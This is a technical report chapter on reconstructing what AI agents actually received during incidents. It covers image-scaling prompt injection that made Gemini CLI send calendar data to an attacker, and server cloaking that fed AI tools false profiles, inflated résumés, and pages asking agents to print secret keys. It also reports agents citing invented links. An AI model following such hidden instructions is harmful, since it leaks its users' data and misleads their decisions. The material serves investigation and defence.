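Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes some characters that most programs don't display. A model can receive these invisible characters as tokens, while a person reading the page or the agent's log sees an ordinary sentence. A printout or screenshot of the log will lose them, and copying the text into a report may too, but an exact copy of the file keeps them. A simple check is to compare the number of characters in the stored text with the number visible on the screen, and list the character codes if they differ.

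Many systems shrink a large image before a model processes it, which can reveal hidden text. Each pixel in the small image is a weighted average of several pixels in the large one, so a pattern too faint to notice at full size can become readable after shrinking. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using this to deliver instructions that the user could not see. The company's researchers gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which they had connected to Zapier, a service that links online accounts. The hidden text led the agent to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The default configuration for Zapier approved every tool call, so Gemini CLI did not ask the user for confirmation.

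The attack also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone, on Gemini's web interface and on Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image, while the model received the small one. An investigator who opens the original file after an incident will find nothing wrong with it.

Shrinking the original image again may not reveal the hidden text. Trail of Bits found that common image libraries implement the same scaling methods differently, and its researchers had to identify each product's method before their attack would work. A reconstruction therefore needs the same library, version and target size, and a clean result from another program doesn't rule out hidden text. Storing the shrunken image avoids this problem. Codex places images inside the request, so 0xkato.xyz could decode one from a recorded request and found that Codex had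 resized it to 1,600 by 1,600 pixels. If the provider shrinks the image after it arrives, the request contains only the larger version, and the investigator has to ask the provider for the smaller one.

Claude Code resizes large images and may lower their quality to meet size limits, which can make small text unreadable. An agent that misreads small print in a screenshot may therefore have received a copy in which that text was illegible. Anthropic advises users to have Claude crop an image if Claude misses fine detail.

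### Which copies settle a dispute

Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong account. The supplier says its website listed the right account, and the operator says the agent paid the account shown on the page. A single copy of the page isn't enough to tell who is right, because the error could have occurred at any step between the server and the model.

The raw response, saved with the final address and the time of the fetch, would show whether the server sent the wrong number. If it sent the right one, the converted text would show whether the converter lost something, such as the strikethrough on the old account. The text the main model received would show whether a length limit or a smaller model's answer left out the correct number. If a smaller model was involved, the operator should also keep its prompt and the text it worked from. For an image, the operator needs the original and the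 version sent to the model. An investigator can then compare each copy with the next to find the step where the error appeared.

If the operator can keep only one copy, it should be the text that the model received, because the investigator may be unable to reproduce it. A smaller model may give a different answer the second time, and a new version of the harness may cut the text somewhere else. Showing who was responsible for the error also requires the raw response, which even a full set of recorded requests doesn't include, so the fetching tool has to save it when the page arrives. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) describes an agent interface that already logs what each tool returned separately from the content supplied to the model.

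Investigators often have only a screenshot from after the incident. It shows the page after a browser has run its scripts, with hidden elements out of sight and images at full size. The site may have sent the agent a different page, or changed since. The screenshot can help show what a user would have noticed, but not what the model received. A screenshot that the agent's own browser took during the run is better evidence. If the harness sent that image to the model, it was part of the input, and the operator should keep it at the size the harness sent.

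## Web pages that show agents something different from what people see

Even when a fetching tool passes on a page in full, the agent can receive text that no human visitor would see. A web server composes its response when a request arrives, so it can send one page to a browser and another to an agent requesting the same address. This is called cloaking, and dishonest sites have long used it to deceive search engines. In the invoice example, an intruder who controls the supplier's server could send agents a false account number and everyone else the right one. The supplier would check its website, find the right number and blame the agent.

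### How a site recognises an agent

Every request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program making the request. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked commercial AI services about pages on two websites they ran and logged the resulting requests. OpenAI's fetcher identified itself as ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's as Claude-User, while xAI's sent the strings of ordinary Safari and Chrome browsers. A one-line rule on the server would therefore detect OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers but miss xAI's. The string doesn't prove who sent the request, because any program can send any string.

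The server also receives the network address the request came from. Requests from OpenAI and Anthropic came from one or two cloud networks, which few people browse from. Those from xAI came from more than a thousand networks, and in a random sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. An agent that runs on the user's own computer normally shares the user's address, so the server can't use the address to tell them apart.

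Agents that drive a full browser leave other traces. Many use automation software that sets a flag called navigator.webdriver, which a script on the page can read (Zychlinski, 2025, *A Whole New World*). Early in 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to their own test sites and visited the sites by hand for comparison (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). They recorded each visitor's address, the opening message of its encrypted connection and its browser's properties. Together, these signals distinguished all six agents from people and from one another, but a single signal could fail. For example, Claude's Chrome extension opened connections the same way as a person's Chrome. The opening message from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, however, matched no other tool's. Settings advertised as hiding an agent often made it easier to detect.

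Websites can also identify an agent by its behaviour. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished seven agents from people and from each other. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, detected only one of the seven with its own system. The same agent may therefore pass as a person on one site and not on another.

Signed requests would let a site verify an agent's identity instead of trusting the name it gives. The agent's company attaches a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the site checks the signature. Cloudflare already has such a scheme, Web Bot Auth, and Chen and colleagues describe similar work at the body that sets internet standards.

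Some agents never contact the site. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* reports that many chatbots seem to take their content from search engine results, much as Codex relies on OpenAI's index by default. In those cases the site responded to the crawler that built the index, perhaps days earlier, so an investigator has to find out what that crawler received.

A server that recognises an agent can refuse the request, set a puzzle, redirect the agent to another address or return an altered page at the same address. A redirect usually shows up in the log, but an altered page does not, because the address is unchanged.

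### Two demonstrations

SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests by the company, which sells security tools for AI systems. In one, SPLX built a website for a fictional designer, Zerphina Quortane. The server sent ordinary browsers a pleasant portfolio, but if the user-agent string belonged to an AI tool, it sent a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed invented failures. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the false profile. Neither ChatGPT nor its rival Perplexity flagged anything wrong.

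In the other test, SPLX wrote a job advertisement, a set of criteria and five résumés, each on its own page. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI tools a version with inflated job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas read the pages from the web and gave her 88 points out of 100, ten more than the next candidate. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés as a person would see them, Carter scored 26 and came last.

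SPLX doesn't report how many times it ran the test. It also changed both the text and its source, since the human versions came from local files instead of the web. But the other four candidates received the same scores in both conditions, which suggests that the text of Carter's résumé made the difference.

The agent's version of the résumé contained false claims but no planted instructions, so a scan for suspicious commands would find nothing. A manager who opened Carter's page to review the decision would see a weak résumé that the agent had ranked first, and would probably conclude that the model had judged badly.

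Zychlinski, who works at the security company JFrog, tested a more direct attack. He built an internal website that showed people ordinary API documentation. When a script on the server detected an agent, it returned a different page, which asked the agent to authenticate with a secret key from the user's computer and gave the command to print it. He visited the site with Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and reports that the attack succeeded "in all cases". In his design, the server returns the real documentation once it has the key, so the user gets a correct answer and has no reason to investigate.

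He doesn't say how many attempts he made or which signals his script used. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse such a request more often. The server's part of the attack would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the model does with the page. An investigator would find the command that printed the key in the agent's log, but a person visiting the site would not see the page that prompted it.

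### How common it is

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many live websites show AI agents something different from what people see. Zychlinski left the question to future work. The 2026 surveys of planted instructions could not have answered it because of how they collected their pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) drew mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a single crawler. Google's researchers scanned the same archive, according to SecurityWeek. A site that reserved its planted text for particular agents would send that crawler the harmless page, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* acknowledges.

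Cloaking against search engines was common in some trades long before AI agents. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), a study mostly by Google staff, estimated that 11.7 percent of the top 100 search results for luxury goods showed Google's crawler something different from what shoppers saw. The figure was 4.9 percent for advertisements tied to weight-loss products and popular apps. The researchers chose those search terms because fraudsters favour them, so the figures are a poor guide to how common cloaking is on the web at large. They do show that people will pay for cloaking when it makes money, and an agent that can spend its user's money is an obvious target.

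### Ordinary reasons for a different page

Most differences between what an agent and a person receive probably have an innocent cause, and the blocking of automated visitors is the easiest to measure. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchant sites with a simple automated client and an automated browser, both of which openly identified themselves. Neither could read the home page at 105 sites (19 percent). The share ranged from 8 percent for sports and venue sites to 43 percent for the 35 travel sites. A blocked agent may receive an error message or a "checking your browser" notice, and its later mistakes may come from working without the page.

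What an agent receives from a website can change when a service such as Cloudflare changes a default setting, even if the site's pages stay the same and its owner made no deliberate choice. Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). A year later, PPC Land reported, the company divided AI traffic into search, agents that act for a person, and the collection of training data, with separate controls for agents.

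Other sites redirect suspected bots to decoy pages. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, for example, uses pages of AI-generated text. Fayolle and colleagues describe it as a way to waste a scraper's time and computing power. If Cloudflare mistook a customer's agent for a scraper, the agent could receive text that no customer of the site had seen.

A site may also offer agents a Markdown version of its pages, which uses fewer tokens because it leaves out the layout code, but some agents may be unable to read it. Chen and colleagues served the same file under different content labels and found that OpenAI's fetcher read it when the label was HTML or plain text, but reported an unsupported type when the label was Markdown. The fetcher had already downloaded the file, so the site's log would show a successful delivery even though the model received only an error.

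Pages also vary between people. A logged-in customer may see a negotiated price, a visitor from Germany may get the German terms, and a phone may get a shorter page. In an A/B test, a site randomly shows visitors one of two versions to learn which works better. An agent often arrives with no login, from a data centre in another country, so it may get a version its user has never seen. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one customer's question from a page they fetched for another, even when the two customers are in different countries.

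### Whether a separate version for agents is legitimate

SPLX argues that companies must make sure their AI systems read "the same reality humans do". On that view, any substantive difference between what the AI reads and what people see is dangerous, because the person responsible for a decision cannot see what it was based on.

Publishers have reasons to treat agents differently. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor that Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. These figures cover bulk crawling, not fetches that answer one user's question, but they explain why many owners no longer want to send automated visitors the full page. Publishers also have a practical reason to offer separate versions, since none of the three API fetchers that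 Chen and colleagues tested ran a page's scripts. A site that relies on scripts has to offer such fetchers something simpler if it wants them to read anything, though Chen and colleagues note that no agreed format exists for content meant for agents.

In earlier work on search engines, Invernizzi and colleagues counted only deceptive differences as cloaking and treated pages adapted to small screens or a visitor's region as harmless. For agents, a reasonable test is whether a person reading the ordinary page and an agent reading its own version would make the same decision. A Markdown copy with the same prices and terms passes, but one that omits the supplier's request to phone before paying fails, even if its author only meant to shorten the page.

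People also disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Zychlinski advises developers to vary their agents' fingerprints so that the agents blend in with human visitors and attackers can't single them out. That would also prevent honest sites from applying their own rules to agents, which signed requests are meant to let them do. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent in its user-agent string.

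An agent that passes as a person will usually have received the same page as everyone else, so an investigator's later visit with an ordinary browser is better evidence of what it read than it would be for an agent the site recognized.

### Comparing repeated fetches

After an incident, an investigator can fetch the page again as an agent would and as a person would, and compare the results. Many pages change every time they load, so the investigator needs several copies of each kind to learn how much the page varies for the same kind of client.

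For example, an investigator might fetch the supplier's payment page five times with the agent's fetching tool and five times with an ordinary browser. For a fair comparison, all the copies must be in the same form, such as the HTML that the server sent. Each copy has 100 lines. Four of them, such as a date and some advertisements, are new on every load. The agent's copies also differ from the browser's in two other lines, the account number and the request to phone before paying. The difference between two copies is the number of lines that appear in only one of them, divided by the number of distinct lines in the pair.

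| Copies compared | Lines in both | Lines in only one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two browser copies | 96 | 8 | 8 ÷ 104 = 7.7% |
| Two agent copies | 96 | 8 | 8 ÷ 104 = 7.7% |
| One browser copy and one agent copy | 94 | 12 | 12 ÷ 106 = 11.3% |

The difference between the groups is about 1.5 times the difference within them, which is a weak warning sign. On a busier page with 20 changing lines, the same two false lines would give a difference of 36.1 percent between the groups and 33.3 percent within them, and an investigator who relied on the total could easily miss the false lines. If the server had replaced 30 lines instead of two on the quieter page, the ratio would have been about 6.6.

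A false account number is a small change, so the investigator should also list every line that appears in every copy in one group and in no copy in the other. In this example, the list contains only the two account numbers and the two versions of the notice. If the agent's version gives the number of the account that received the money, the case against the site is strong.

An A/B test could produce the same pattern by chance. If the site picks one of two versions at random on each visit, the probability that all five agent copies get one version and all five browser copies get the other is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. With one copy of each kind, it would be 1 in 2. This calculation fails if the site uses a cookie or an address to keep showing a visitor the same version, as many A/B tests do. If all the agent fetches come from one address and all the browser fetches from another, the site in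 effect makes only two random choices, and the groups will split perfectly half the time. The investigator should therefore clear cookies and vary the address within each group.

The two kinds of client should also differ in only one respect at a time. If changing only the user-agent string changes the account number on the page, the site is serving different content based on that string. If the page changes only when the request comes from a data centre, the cause may be a regional edition or a bot filter.

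Invernizzi and colleagues automated this kind of comparison. To learn how cloaking works, they obtained ten cloaking programs from underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188. They built 11 client profiles that combined basic fetchers, desktop browsers and phones with different names and networks, and fetched each page three times with each profile. Their software compared text, page structure, images, screenshots, topics and network requests. It divided the difference between profiles by the usual variation within a profile, and a classifier used the results to detect cloaking.

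They tested it on 94,946 pages, 75,079 from popular websites and 19,867 from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. The system classified 95.5 percent correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the ordinary pages and missed 18.0 percent of the shops. Some false alarms occurred because a site had changed its content between fetches or because Cloudflare had blocked some of the visits. Many of the missed shops returned errors at random, so copies from the same profile differed as much as copies from different profiles. Other shops in the set turned out not to cloak, so the true miss rate was probably lower.

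If an investigator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a site cloaked, these error rates mean that a positive result raises the probability to about 99 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to about 15 percent. If someone scanned sites at random and one in 100 cloaked, about half of the positive results would be false. The rates come from counterfeit shops that were trying to fool Google's crawler years ago, and an investigator with a laptop and two kinds of client should expect to miss more cloaking.

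### Why a matching refetch does not clear the site

A site may have stopped cloaking by the time the investigator looks, perhaps because the owner cleaned up after a break-in or an attacker removed the false page once the payment arrived. But even a site that is still cloaking can pass the investigator's check. Invernizzi and colleagues examined programs that make this possible.

Two of the programs logged visitors' addresses and showed the hidden content to each address only once in 24 hours. An investigator who fetched the page five times from one office would get the hidden version at most once, and might dismiss it as a glitch. One program came with a list of more than 51 million addresses to deceive, including those of 30 security companies and several universities, where an investigator is likely to work. Those programs hid fraud from search engines and security staff, but a site that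 targets agents can use the same lists. Zychlinski's design sends the harmless page to security crawlers and to any visitor the server can't identify.

Imitating the agent is also difficult. An investigator can easily copy its user-agent string, but matching its network address, the opening message of its encrypted connection and its browser properties requires the same software on the same network. If a site responds only to signed requests, nobody but the agent's company can run the test. The investigator should therefore repeat the fetch through the original product if possible, with the same version and settings.

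But with that approach, the provider may answer from a stored copy without contacting the site. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI reused a page for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic and xAI could do so for a day or more. Five fetches in that period might all return the same copy, and the investigator would learn nothing about how the site treats agents. However, the stored copy may be the one the agent received. Anthropic's API reports when it retrieved each page. If that time is earlier than the payment, the investigator may have recovered the text the model used, so it is worth requesting the page through the same tool as soon as possible after an incident.

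Unless investigators get lucky, only a copy made during the run can show what the site sent. The fetching tool should save the raw response and the request, including the user-agent string, any cookies and the IP address it came from. Without those request details, nobody can later imitate the client closely enough to test the site.

Even that copy shows only what the agent received. Proving that people saw something else requires a copy of the page as people saw it, made at about the same time. An operator whose agent makes payments can arrange this easily by having the harness load the page a second time, in an ordinary browser on a different network. If the account numbers differ, the harness holds the payment and the investigator has both pages. Matching numbers would not rule out cloaking, since the site might recognise both clients.

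## Documents and web pages that change after the run

Suppose a purchasing agent reads a supplier's price page on 3 March 2026 and orders 200 desk lamps at $24.50 each. On 5 March the supplier cuts the price to $18.50. A week later, a manager opens the page and asks why the agent overpaid by $1,200. The supplier sends every visitor the same page, so comparing what an agent and a person receive would not explain the difference in price.

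An investigator who goes back to an agent's sources can run into four problems. The page may be gone. It may still load but show different text. The search tool may have given the agent a stored copy that was already out of date. Or the text may have come from a private document store whose operator has since rebuilt the index, so the same query returns different passages.

### How fast pages vanish and change

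*When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), checked about a million addresses that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38 percent of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 8 percent of the pages from 2023, most of which were only about half a year old. Tweets disappeared faster. Of nearly five million from spring 2023, 3 percent disappeared within a day, 10 percent within a week and 15 percent within a month. About 6 percent disappeared and later came back, so an investigator should check a missing post more than once.

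Pew counted a page as lost only if the server returned one of nine error codes or no valid response, so its figures leave out pages that still load but with different text. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) measured such changes in web pages cited in scientific articles. To establish what a page contained when it was cited, they looked for one archived copy from before the article's publication and one from after, and kept the pair only if the texts matched on four similarity measures. This left 241,091 references to compare with the live pages. By August 2015, the text had changed for 76 percent of them.

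Even a new line in a footer counts as a change in that figure. By a looser standard, which requires an average similarity above 80 out of 100, about 60 to 70 percent of the references from 2012 still led to much the same text three years later. The first few weeks matter more to an investigator. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a median of 95 percent of a page's elements survived one week, 63 percent survived five weeks and 11 percent survived a year. A price is probably among the first elements to change. The manager looking at the lamp page gets no sign that it has changed, whereas a missing page would produce an error message.

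### Checking an agent's links afterwards

A web server reports success with the status code 200, and many link checkers treat that code as proof that the page is still there. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 7,293 pages with a simple client and found that 20.9 percent of the successful responses lacked the page's main content. Some contained only a frame that scripts would have filled in, and others were bot checks or error pages. A language model labeled the responses, and a second review of part of the sample lowered the estimate for that part from 25.5 to 20.0 percent.

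Error pages returned with a 200 status can make a source look as if it has changed. For pages cited in a set of expert-checked answers, counting every 200 response as the real page raised the apparent rate of silent change from 5.8 to 21.9 percent. An investigator can guard against this by requesting a second address on the same site that can't exist, such as one made from a random string. If the site returns nearly the same text for both, the "changed" page is probably an error page. Zhang combined this test with checks for very short text and for redirects to the home page, which together caught 86 percent of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the good ones.

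Agents also cite addresses that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that between 5 and 18 percent of the links from ten models and agents did not work. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, had no copy. By this rule, all the dead links from four OpenAI models were invented, while about 65 percent of those from OpenAI's deep research agent had once led to real pages.

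Rao's rule also counts a real page as invented if no crawler ever saved it. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, the Internet Archive checked Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses, nearly all of which must once have existed. About 26 percent were dead, including 16 percent that the Wayback Machine had saved and 10 percent that it had not. The rule would therefore have labelled almost four in ten of the dead pages as invented. The agent's own fetch log is better evidence, because an address from which the tool retrieved a page did exist.

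An agent can cite a working link and still misreport the page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More than 94 percent of each model's links worked, but the cited pages supported 39 to 77 percent of the claims. The evaluators fetched the pages again after each agent finished. Model error probably explains most of the mismatches, but the evaluators would have needed the text the agent received to rule out a changed page in any one case.

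Changing pages also undermine tests of web agents. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12 percent of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection built on real websites, expired within a year. Testers then repair their tasks in different ways. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the makers of one agent dropped 55 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark as "impossible", though many were only hard, and another company changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars. Two scores on the benchmark may therefore come from different tests. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the data behind a task can change, which makes its answer key wrong. The benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) logs each change as a new version and archives the old ones, so that readers can still interpret earlier results. If an investigator reruns an agent on live websites months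 after an incident, a different outcome may likewise come from the websites and not from the agent.

### Out-of-date copies from search tools

Suppose the supplier had cut the price on 1 March, two days before the order, but the agent's search tool still held a copy from February. The live page and the supplier's price history would both show $18.50 for the day of the order. An investigator would conclude that the model had misread the page, even though the text it received listed $24.50.

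In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 20 websites give each visiting crawler its own invented details, such as a person's home town, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated details that only one crawler had received, that crawler had supplied the chatbot's copy of the site. Once a crawler had indexed a site, taking the site offline or asking crawlers to stay away did little to keep its content out of the answers, because chatbots could answer from stored copies.

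A supplier could adapt this technique by putting a version number in the text of its price page. If the number survives conversion, the agent's log will show which version the model received.

The search tool should record when it or its supplier captured the page, as well as when it answered the agent. Some tools, unlike Anthropic's interface, return only text and an address, but the investigator can still estimate the capture date from the text. A copy can't be older than the latest event it mentions, and if it matches an archived version, that version's dates narrow the range.

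### Document stores with a rebuilt index

Many companies let agents search internal contracts, manuals and policies. In a common design, the software splits each document into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these lists in an index. It converts the agent's query the same way and returns the few passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Operators update the index whenever they add a document, and rebuild it when they split documents differently or switch to another model for producing the numbers.

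Suppose the purchasing agent searched its company's document store for the rules on lighting orders and received the top three passages, with scores of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78. The third required a negotiated quote for any order above 100 units. The policy didn't change, but the next day the operator added a new catalogue, and one of its passages scores 0.80 on the same query. That passage now ranks third, so the search no longer returns the rule about quotes. An investigator who repeats the search would conclude that the agent never received the rule, when in fact it received the rule and ignored it.

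*Agent Incident Forensics*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends storing every tool result in full. Its example is the Air Canada chatbot, which quoted a refund policy that contradicted other pages on the airline's website. Without the text that the search returned, nobody can tell whether the model made up the policy or the search supplied the wrong document. The recommendation is based on experience, and there seem to be no published figures on how often rebuilding an index changes what agents receive.

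| What to save for each search | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Text of every passage returned | What the search gave the agent |
| Name and version of each document | Whether the passage was current |
| Index version, with its settings | Whether anyone can repeat the search |
| Query, with filters such as the user's access rights | Whether the agent searched for the right thing |
| Ranking scores, including a few passages that just missed | Why one passage came back and another didn't |

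As with web pages, the text matters most, because the other items aren't enough to reproduce it reliably. Many indexes give up some accuracy for speed, and building one can involve random choices, so even an index rebuilt from the same documents may return slightly different passages.

### What a link, a hash and a full copy prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length, and changing one digit in the file gives a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from the hash to the file.

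| What the agent's log holds | What it proves about the lamp page | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A link | The agent requested this address | What the page contained |
| A hash | Whether a candidate copy is identical to what the tool received | The price, unless someone kept a copy |
| A full copy | The price, if the copy is genuine | Whether anyone altered the copy later |
| A full copy, with its hash lodged with an outsider on 3 March | The price in the copy, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the supplier's server really sent it |

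If only a hash of the page was saved, the investigator can hash today's page and find that the two don't match. This shows that the page changed, but the change might be only the date in the footer. If the supplier finds the old page in a backup and its hash matches, the price on the page during the run was $24.50. If no copy survives, the hash is nearly useless.

An investigator can recover a missing price from a hash if they know every other character. A computer can try each amount from $0.01 to $999.99, which is 99,999 candidates, until the hash matches. This could work for a short machine-readable price record, but on an ordinary web page, a rotating advertisement or a session number would usually prevent a match.

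The log should also say what the tool hashed, because the hash of the HTML won't match the hash of the converted text.

Many servers send a version label called an ETag, or the date of the last change, along with the page. Jones and colleagues examined 120,734 pairs of archived copies in which one of these labels was the same, and found that the text was identical on all four measures in 98.9 percent of the pairs. A fetching tool can save the labels with almost no overhead. If the page's current label matches the one in the log, the page probably hasn't changed. If it doesn't match, the supplier can search its backups for the version with the logged label.

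### Public web archives

If neither the operator nor the supplier kept a copy, a public archive may have one. An archive's crawler requests a page and usually writes the server's response to a WARC (Web ARChive) file, which can hold the HTML, images and scripts, with the time each was captured. Replay software reassembles the page for a browser. An agent's fetching tool could write WARC files too, and an investigator could open them with the same software.

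Most public archives support Memento, a standard for requesting past versions of a web page (explained in Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023, *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*). A program sends an address and a date, and the archive normally returns the copy closest to that date. The program can also request a list of all its copies of the page, and some services combine the lists of several archives.

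The archived copy closest in time to the order may not match the page the agent saw. Suppose the archives hold the lamp page from 27 February and from 6 March. The later copy is one day closer to the order, but it shows the new price. The investigator should therefore compare the copies on either side of the order. Here they differ, so the price changed between those dates, perhaps before the order. If they matched, the page would probably have been the same on 3 March, although the supplier could have changed the price and changed it back.

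Jones and colleagues found matching earlier and later archived copies for only about 30 percent of more than a million references. Another 14 percent had no archived copy, and for 32 percent the two copies differed. Archive coverage of news may be getting worse. In April 2026, Lozo reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive* that 241 sites, including 23 news organisations, were blocking the Wayback Machine. According to *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026), they often worry that AI companies will train on the archived articles without permission.

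An archived copy can also show the wrong price. A crawler that saves only the HTML misses a price that a script loads. When someone opens the archived page, the script may fail and leave a gap, or it may fetch current data from the live website, as *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016) describes. The lamp page from 27 February would then show today's price. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, 2023) reports a related fault in archived copies of CNN's home page, where the HTML and the data that fills it could come from different times. Readers can't easily notice this because the page looks complete.

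The date on an archived page is normally the capture time of its main HTML file. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) points out that the page's other parts may come from other times, and Aturban, Nelson and Weigle report gaps from seconds to years. For *Challenges in Timestamping Archived Web Pages* (2017), they opened the same archived page in August and October 2017. It showed a carbon dioxide level of 406.31 parts per million in August and 270.31 in October. An investigator who relies on a number in an archived page should check when the archive captured the file that contains it.

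An archive's crawler may also have received a different page than the agent did. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations and found that between 7 and 15 percent blocked automated visits. The archived copy could therefore contain a bot check instead of the content the agent saw, such as a price.

### Whether the copy is genuine

If the company that runs the purchasing agent produces a saved page showing $24.50, the manager may suspect that someone edited it, since a saved web page is a text file that anyone can change. A copy in an independent archive is more convincing because neither side controls it, but people have disputed those copies too. In 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog posts or their archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban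 and colleagues note that the Archive could have made a stronger case if an independent service had been checking the pages for changes.

An outsider can change how an archived page looks without breaking into the archive. Researchers at the University of Washington changed how a 2011 snapshot of reuters.com looked to everyone who opened it in the Wayback Machine, while the stored data stayed the same.

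An archive's own operator can alter its saved pages, as happened in 2026. *The Disintegration Loops* (Nelson, 2026) describes how archive.today replaced a name in an archived page with the name of a blogger its webmaster was in dispute with, and later changed it back. Nelson calls this the first known case of a major web archive maliciously altering its contents. Wikipedia's editors proved the change with copies of the altered page that they had saved in other archives. Wikipedia then blacklisted archive.today, and its newsletter, The Signpost (2026), cites a report that editors began removing 695,000 links to the site. Nelson warns that copying pages from one archive to another loses detail each time. He thinks it is best for archives to share the original WARC files, which they rarely do.

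*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes storing hashes of archived pages in several independent archives, because someone who compromises one archive could also change the hashes stored there. But hashing a page as it appears in a browser doesn't work well. Aturban and colleagues opened 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days, and 88 percent produced more than one hash. Archives add banners, rewrite links and run scripts, and any of these can change the hash without tampering. Hashing the stored WARC file avoids the problem, but the public usually can't download that file.

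The supplier's records may be better evidence than any archive. Its order system should show what it charged, and its website software may keep earlier versions of the page. The supplier might have an interest in the outcome, so a record it created before the dispute is more reliable than one it prepares afterwards. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages cryptographically, so an order confirmation from 3 March that states the price may carry the supplier's signature. Checking that signature later requires the public key in use at the time.

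The company that runs the agent can also sign its captures and have an outside service timestamp them. This shows who made the copy and that it existed by a certain time, but not that the supplier's server sent it. A record of the encrypted web connection doesn't prove this either, because both ends share the keys and the agent's side could have forged it. Systems such as TLSNotary have a third party take part in the connection so that the client can't make up the response alone. The company has to set this up before the run, anyone relying on the proof has to trust that the third party didn't collude, and the proof covers only what the server sent to that one client.

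As a precaution, the harness can ask an independent archive, such as the Internet Archive or perma.cc, to save the page just before the agent places an order. If the archive's copy shows the same price as the operator's, the manager has little reason to doubt the operator's copy. If the prices differ, the supplier may have sent the archive's crawler a different page, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the operator's copy is false.

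## How compaction, clearing and truncation rewrite the context

A genuine copy of the lamp page shows what the fetching tool returned on 3 March. If the purchasing agent read 40 more pages before it ordered the lamps, the harness or the provider may have removed the lamp page from the context by then. Compaction would have replaced it with a summary, and clearing would have left a placeholder. Truncation, which here means dropping the oldest messages, could have left nothing in its place.

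Most coding sessions are never compacted. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, an analysis of 8,058 public sessions, found at least one compaction in 17.4 percent of Codex sessions and 4.4 percent of Claude sessions. The Codex sessions with compactions averaged about four each, and the top 1 percent of them had 37 or more. Across both agents, 79 percent of compactions followed a tool result rather than a user's message, so they happened mid-task, when the user may not have been watching.

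### Summaries written by the harness

Codex has a token threshold for each model, set below the size of the context window. When a conversation crosses it, Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary to replace it. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this process based on Codex version 0.125.0. The summarising call has its own input and output, so an investigator should look for its record as well as the record of the call that did the harm.

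Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs. If it needs a summary, it resends the conversation with a summarising instruction added as a final user message, according to *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, an outsider's reading of the source code. It then rebuilds the context around the summary, restoring the project's main instruction file and, according to Anthropic, rereading up to five of the files Claude has worked on. It restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. The model may receive a newer version of a reread file than the one it saw before. Claude Code loads rules that apply only to certain folders when Claude opens a matching file. These rules become part of the conversation, so the summary replaces them along with everything else, and they do not come back automatically.

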